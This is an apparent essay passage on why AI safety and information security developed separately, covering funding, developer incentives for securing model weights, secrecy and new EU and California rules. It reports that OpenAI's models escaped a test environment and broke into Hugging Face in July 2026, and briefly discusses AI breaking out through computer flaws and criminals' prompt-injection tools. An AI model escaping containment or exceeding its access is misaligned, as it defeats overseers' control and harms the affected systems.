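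The call showed how little the two groups knew about each other's habits. Interested readers had to fill in a form that required a Google account. One commenter refused, and pointed out that many security-minded people would do the same because they avoid giving Google their data.

Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated demand for about 3 to 15 security experts in jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risks. They thought it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 within ten years. This forecast was too cautious, at least if security jobs at frontier developers count, because Anthropic's security team alone had a few dozen members by early 2024.

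Interest grew slowly at first, and Ladish and Heim did not publish their follow-up to the 2019 call until 2022. It grew faster in 2023. In February, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote that one more good person might plausibly help as much in security as in alignment. In April, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours added the field to its top recommendations in *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* (2023).

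The same month, Allison Duettmann, who runs the non-profit Foresight Institute, published a five-part series of posts on what security and cryptography could offer AI safety. In it, she argued that people who worry about an AI persuading or bribing someone to let it onto the internet assume it couldn't break out through flaws in the computers that hold it. Computers, she wrote, have never been that secure. OpenAI's models proved her right in July 2026, when they got out of a test environment without persuading anyone to help.

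Duettmann also thought the main obstacle to better security was adoption. Engineers already knew how to build some much safer systems, but a multi-trillion-dollar industry ran on the old ones. She suggested that AI safety researchers go to the big security conferences and invite security researchers to their own workshops. The Foresight Institute still runs seminars and awards a prize in this area through its *Secure AI* programme.

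In August 2023, some people in AI safety held a half-day meeting in Las Vegas, within walking distance of DEF CON, a large annual gathering of hackers. *Announcing the Existential InfoSec Forum* (calebp, 2023) described it as an event for people who wanted to use information security to reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. Ladish later put attendance at about 100. The organisers held a full-day event the next year, advertised in *Consider attending the AI Security Forum '24* (2024). They had dropped "existential" from the name, which probably made it easier for security engineers to justify the trip to their employers.

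By 2025, the network of people working across both fields was still small, but its members were helping to write the rules for frontier developers. About 200 people attended the *Paris AI Security Forum 2025* (2025), including staff from governments, AI companies and security teams. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave a talk there on why security people should care about controlling misaligned AI. Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of the forum's organisers, was also a vice-chair of a group that drafted the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

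### Different jobs and different fears

Farlow, who has worked in both fields, thinks people in each are trying to prevent different things. When she asks security professionals what AI security means, they talk about using AI for attack or defence, securing their employers' AI products, protecting frontier developers, and complying with rules on privacy and risk. They don't mention losing control of a very capable AI. She thinks this is because nobody pays them to think about it. A hospital's head of security may lose their job if criminals lock the patient records this year, but the hospital won't blame its security staff for failing to prevent a superintelligence.

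Differences in vocabulary make the uneven engagement worse. Farlow writes in *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern* that people in cybersecurity often hear AI safety described in abstract, philosophical terms and take it for "Terminator doom stuff". She believes that many of them share the underlying worries about fragile systems, bad incentives and loss of control, and that someone needs to translate between the two communities.

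Translation will help only if the two groups mostly agree. A commenter on the 2019 call, who had done a little security work and knew many people in the field, reported that many of them had considered effective altruists' worries about global catastrophes and thought them wrong. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the best ways to do good, and many people in AI safety belong to it.) Yet many of the same security people feared that surveillance could lead to a totalitarian state that nobody could ever overthrow, so they were clearly willing to think about remote and extreme outcomes. They seem to have found the particular arguments weak, and different wording would not have changed that.

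Farlow's best evidence for her view comes from her own course, in which security staff train a model, build a system around it and watch someone manipulate it. She says that participants always finish it alarmed about AI safety and wanting to do something. But she sells the course, as she acknowledges, and the participants either chose to come or were sent by their employers. She also doesn't report how many of them went on to work on the problem. Watching a model obey the wrong person is good evidence that AI products are easy to manipulate, but much weaker evidence about whether a future model will have dangerous goals of its own.

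The difference in jobs explains why an ordinary security team ignores superintelligence, but not why so few security researchers, who have more freedom to choose their subjects, studied it. It also doesn't explain why people in AI safety, who thought mostly about superintelligence, took so long to seek help with security.

### Fatigue with AI marketing

Security staff also had reason to distrust anyone who told them that AI was about to change everything. Farlow says vendors had sold them "revolutionary" AI products for more than a decade, and many of these helped only slightly or not at all. By the time chatbots arrived, many security staff had stopped listening to such claims. Some even doubt that Anthropic's Mythos can do what the company says.

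Other practitioners describe a similar market. In March 2026, Joshua Saxe, who writes a newsletter on AI and security, published a list of hard questions for people to ask vendors at RSA, one of the security industry's main trade conferences. The list covers companies selling AI for security and companies selling security for AI. It is presumably useful because buyers often hear exaggerated claims.

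Fatigue is a plausible reason for ignoring a warning, but it should fade once people see a product work. It also can't explain neglect by the AI safety community, which tended to take claims about AI's future abilities very seriously.

In January 2026 Saxe gave a simpler reason for the slow response. Companies were giving AI agents access to more of their systems, but attackers were not yet exploiting them. A security manager with a limited budget could reasonably prioritize known attackers without being tired of AI or confused by the vocabulary. That reason is weaker now because by August criminals were developing their own prompt injection tools.

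### Separate careers and meeting places

AI safety and AI security developed as separate research fields. Qi and colleagues note that an influential 2016 paper on AI safety by Amodei and others concentrated on accidents and treated security as a closely related field. In 2021 the organisers of a workshop on both subjects, at a leading machine learning conference, noted that the communities differed and called for them to work together. Two years later, the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, still recommended that people working on safety learn from transport and healthcare, and referred people working on security to NIST's own cybersecurity guidance.

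Farlow points out that the groups also read different things. Security professionals who want to learn about AI risk will turn to security blogs, video channels and local hacker conferences, but the main arguments about catastrophic risk are on forums that few of them visit. Those who become interested will mostly find openings in compliance or in securing a company's AI products. Jobs on catastrophic risk are fewer, and many require an unusual background.

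The separation wastes effort. 80,000 Hours says in its 2026 career guide that most leaders in AI safety have little hands-on security experience, and that some don't realise when their ideas repeat existing security work. A security engineer who joined them could save them months of work.

The AI safety community took some time to decide whom to recruit. The 2019 call mainly addressed people who already cared about catastrophic risk and could learn security. One commenter thought this worth trying, but suspected that security was unusually hard to master through an ordinary career path, and suggested also persuading established experts to care about catastrophic risk. By 2024 many newcomers were following the original advice. Jarrah (2024), in *We need non-cybersecurity people [too]*, describes being asked how to retrain in cybersecurity so often that a warning about oversupply seemed necessary.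 80,000 Hours now puts established experts first, saying that a security expert can learn enough about AI much faster than an AI specialist can learn security.

Separate meeting places help keep the two communities apart, but they are also partly a result of the division, because people hold a joint conference once enough of them want to attend one. The annual forums began only after Open Philanthropy had looked for a security expert and 80,000 Hours had recommended the field, so they are as much a sign of growing interest as a cause of it.

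### How research money was divided

Qi and colleagues cite American research funding as an example of the split. The National Science Foundation (NSF) ran a programme on safe AI that excluded work on adversaries, while the defence research agency DARPA funded that work through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme.

NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, offered $20 million over two years for about nine awards a year. The researchers it funded were supposed to make AI systems that stay reliable in unfamiliar conditions and don't competently pursue the wrong objective. An NSF official told Federal News Network that the aim was to apply what engineers had learned about safety from bridges and aeroplanes. Bridges mostly fail by accident, so this tradition offers less guidance on defending against deliberate attacks.

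Open Philanthropy and the related foundation Good Ventures were partners in the programme. Open Philanthropy's staff had asked for more security experts in 2019, yet the safety programme it backed turned security proposals away. It may have had a sensible reason, since work on adversaries already had other funders and work on accidents in very capable systems had few.

GARD took the opposite approach. DARPA (2019) announced it with the example of a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit. GARD funded defences meant to work against broad categories of attack, and better ways to test them. According to DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception*, researchers from companies such as IBM and Google produced a public platform for testing defences and a set of tools for developers. In March 2024, DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology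 to shield military AI systems from trickery* reported that DARPA had handed GARD's results to the Pentagon's AI office.

This arrangement would have been awkward for a researcher who wanted to study accidents and attacks together. But it can't have caused the divide, because NSF announced its programme in February 2023, five years after Open Philanthropy began its failed search. NSF also funded work on adversaries outside this programme. For example, *SecureNN* (2023), a project under its computer systems division, aimed to protect vehicles and similar machines from attacks on their AI. Another NSF award supports defences for AI systems that face both adversaries and ordinary changes in their data.

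Funding was more divided than terminology. DARPA called attacks on machine learning an "acute safety challenge" in its 2019 announcement, using "safety" for exactly the kind of work that NSF later excluded from a safety programme. Officials at both agencies probably reflected an existing division among researchers, and then made it a little harder to work across.

### Who pays for security and who benefits

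Ladish offered an economic explanation in his 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. AI companies have reasons to protect their weights, because the weights are valuable property and most of their staff don't want a catastrophe. He thought these reasons might be enough for a company to reach SL3, and for a few to reach SL4. They would not be enough for SL5, because a company that spent around a third of its budget on security would fall behind competitors that spent less.

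Suppose that better security would cost a developer $1 billion and cut the chance of a theft from 30 to 10 per cent. A theft would cost the developer $2 billion in lost business and the rest of the world $20 billion in damage. Everyone together would gain 0.2 × $22 billion, or $4.4 billion, so the investment is well worth making. But the developer would gain only 0.2 × $2 billion, or $400 million, and would therefore lose $600 million by making it.

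Competition makes the problem harder. Suppose one developer spends a billion dollars to cut its risk of theft from 30 to 10 per cent, while a rival with an equally good model stays at 30 per cent. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least one of the two models falls only from 51 to 37 per cent, and the rival can spend its own billion dollars on a better model. Ladish called this a "tragedy of the commons". He expected that even if a few companies did everything they could, others would not, and the world would still be in a bad position.

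He concluded that only heavy government involvement could get companies to SL5. One reason was money. Another was that companies can't tell whether they have succeeded, because the testers they hire aren't allowed to act as a foreign state would, such as by planting spies among the staff or tampering with a supplier's software. Employment law also limits how thoroughly a company can screen applicants. But he didn't want governments to take over, because American agencies have been hacked too and struggle to pay top engineers, and because he feared giving any government sole control of such a powerful technology. He favoured a partnership but admitted he had no clear plan for one.

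This is the most convincing explanation for weak protection against states, because it shows how a company could understand the danger perfectly and still underinvest. It also explains why developers protect themselves better against criminals, since this costs less and a theft by criminals would embarrass them in front of customers.

Ladish's argument about developers' incentives explains much less about the two communities. Those incentives don't determine what security researchers at universities study or what AI safety charities fund. If anything, charities should have been especially keen to fund work on a problem that companies had too little reason to solve. The argument also applies less well to vulnerable AI products. A company that deploys a chatbot suffers much of the harm when someone manipulates it, so it has a stronger reason to pay for protection, although its customers may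 suffer too.

### Evidence that stays secret

Farlow worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency until 2023. She says people there already treated AI security as a serious strategic matter, while many practitioners and academics outside had never heard the term. When she left to start a company, she found that "the only evidence that this was a real problem was classified".

Ladish makes a related point about espionage in general. Documents leaked from the US National Security Agency list its targets, and most of those operations had never become known in any other way. If other states' spies are as discreet, a company that has found no intruder has learned very little about whether it has one. A security manager who asks for money to stop an attacker no one has detected will have trouble getting it.

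Secrecy probably delayed work on protecting weights, but it can't explain the neglect of attacks on AI products. Academics had published such attacks for years, and DARPA's altered stop sign appeared in a public announcement. Outsiders also have to take classified evidence on trust from people who often have a professional interest in the answer.

### Doubts within AI safety

One reason some people in AI safety had for paying little attention to security was that it might be useless against a superintelligence. The cryptographer Wei Dai argued that defenders are usually at a disadvantage outside cryptography, and that a general solution would require understanding what everyone involved wants. He thought that reaching this understanding would more or less mean solving alignment. On this view, researchers might as well work on alignment directly.

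The argument has some force against relying on containment to hold a hostile superintelligence, but much less against protecting models from theft by people, which is what worried Zabel and Muehlhauser. A developer that expects someone to steal its model has less reason to spend time on safety tests, however good its alignment research is. So even a researcher who trusts only alignment has a reason to want better security while that work continues. Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote that, as far as they knew, this was already a common view in 2019 among people who had studied the subject for years. If they were right, outright rejection of security can't have been the main obstacle.

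Low expectations about the number of jobs may have mattered more. In the comments on the 2019 call, one reader reported seeing people advise against security careers. The reply was that the main concern had been that there might be few important roles in the next couple of decades, probably fewer than in AI policy. That was a reasonable guess at the time, but such advice is partly self-fulfilling. If few people train in security, organisations have few people to hire and the field stays small.

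The other doubt is whether work like Farlow's on present-day products counts as AI safety. Farlow recalls that in 2020 effective altruists didn't count AI security among their causes at all. The 80,000 Hours guide keeps part of this distinction. It includes jailbreaks, poisoned data and stolen weights, but calls conventional cybersecurity with AI tools useful and "not our focus".

This choice of priorities is defensible for people who want to prevent the worst outcomes. But security professionals are most likely to first encounter AI through an ordinary product at work, and if AI safety groups show no interest in that work, they lose the easiest way to start a conversation with them.

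### What changed in 2025 and 2026

If vocabulary and separate meeting places were the main barriers, interest should have risen gradually as the forums and courses expanded. If security staff were instead waiting for evidence, interest should have jumped when AI began causing damage they recognised.

Most of what happened in 2026 fits the second prediction better. In April, Anthropic delayed the release of Mythos and said the model had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. 80,000 Hours reports that the Firefox team fixed more security bugs in its first month with Mythos than in the previous year. People who had heard too many sales pitches could now examine a list of real flaws in software they used. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

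The public investigation of that break-in reached people who don't usually read about AI safety. The security blogger Rudy Faile told readers to stop what they were doing and read the safety researchers' report, calling it "the most important 91 pages I've read this year". One blogger doesn't represent five million security professionals, but Faile recommended the report to anyone with a stake in security, even though it was about how AI agents behave and reason. Security readers could follow it without help because it described an intrusion.

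Growing funding for AI safety, hiring by developers, and the contacts the forums had built over three years also contributed. With only a few months of events to go on, we can't separate their effects. But these slow causes had been present for some time, and none changed suddenly in the spring of 2026.

Greater interest in AI among security professionals hasn't always led to new thinking. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, Schneier (2026) discusses AI's growing hacking ability and a statement from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. He observes that security professionals had been recommending everything in the statement for years, if not decades, and that much of it had come up at a congressional hearing in 1998. The old advice is probably still right, since an AI that finds flaws faster makes it more urgent to fix them. But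 someone can follow all of it without taking an interest in whether the AI has dangerous goals, so stronger hacking models gave the security profession less reason to care about alignment than about AI in general.

### New legal duties

Laws could change the incentives that Ladish described. Two now require frontier developers to deal with security, one in Europe and one in California.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them adequately. The code of practice that Rajkumar and others helped to draft describes one way to comply. According to ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, the code calls for "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for models and their physical infrastructure throughout a model's life, to prevent theft and unauthorised access or release. It also covers insider threats and the physical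 security of buildings.

How much protection is adequate depends partly on the company. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the measures vary with a "Security Goal", which names the attackers a developer aims to stop. A developer that aims to stop criminals and insiders needs to do far less than one that aims to stop a capable state.

Companies must comply with the Act, but the code is voluntary, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that they may show compliance in other ways. Signing the code isn't conclusive evidence that a company has obeyed the law. The Act's duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Under the timetable in the Act, the European Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models or order a recall followed a year later.

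California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It relies on publicity, requiring large frontier developers to write, follow and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law covers tampering with model weights as well as theft. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must describe, among other things, how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders.

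| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main security duty | Protect models and infrastructure adequately | Describe and follow practices for securing unreleased weights |
| Who sets the level | The developer sets a goal, and regulators can judge whether it complies with the Act | Mostly the developer |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement scheduled from August 2026 | Since January 2026 |

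SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for this and prefers the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed, because it required reasonable cybersecurity protections. Public disclosure also works less well for security than for most subjects. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that developers may remove details from the published framework to protect cybersecurity, trade secrets or national security. Readers may therefore learn little about how strong a company's defences are.

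In the example of the $1 billion investment, the investment would pay for itself only if a law cost a careless developer more than $600 million in expected fines or lost sales. A duty to publish a description is unlikely to cost that much. The European rules might, because a regulator that can order a recall can threaten a company's income. They would also apply to every developer that sells in Europe, which would reduce the disadvantage of being careful. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the code may influence what people expect of frontier developers around the world. METR (2025) has drawn up a template that lets a company meet the code and SB 53 with one framework.

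Another reason Farlow is optimistic about regulation is that compliance rules create budgets for training, and some of the people trained may later work on larger risks. This is plausible, and it is how many security teams first came to deal with AI. However, Farlow sells training, so she has a commercial interest in this argument. The security duties in the code and SB 53 also apply to only a handful of frontier developers, so they create no training budget at a hospital that has just bought a chatbot.

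### Which kind of AI security gained

The two communities directed their new interest at different things. Within AI safety, the largest share seems to have gone to protecting developers. Farlow said so in 2026, the Californian law is about model weights, and Anthropic and OpenAI have been hiring people to catch spies. Interest in protecting against a developer's own models also grew after the July break-in. This work uses many of the same controls as protecting developers, and it is the part of security that alignment researchers most easily see as their own subject.

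Most of the excitement in the security profession has been about AI as a tool for hacking and defence. Mythos mattered to the Firefox team because it found bugs in the browser, and those bugs would matter even if nobody ever stole the model, manipulated it or lost control of it. Saxe warned in March that the most effective AI tools could serve attackers or defenders and were so far helping attackers more. That is a serious concern, but it has little to do with protecting models.

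The security of AI products has also grown, mainly because companies are deploying agents and criminals have started to attack them. Much of that growth is commercial, since a bank will pay to stop outsiders from giving instructions to its AI assistant regardless of what its managers think about superintelligence. Farlow's complaint that the AI safety community undervalues this work still seems fair, but the work depends less on that community's approval than it did when she started her company. Preventing a foreign state from stealing an unreleased model has no comparable group of paying customers, so charities and governments have good reason to give it more attention than its share of the market would suggest.
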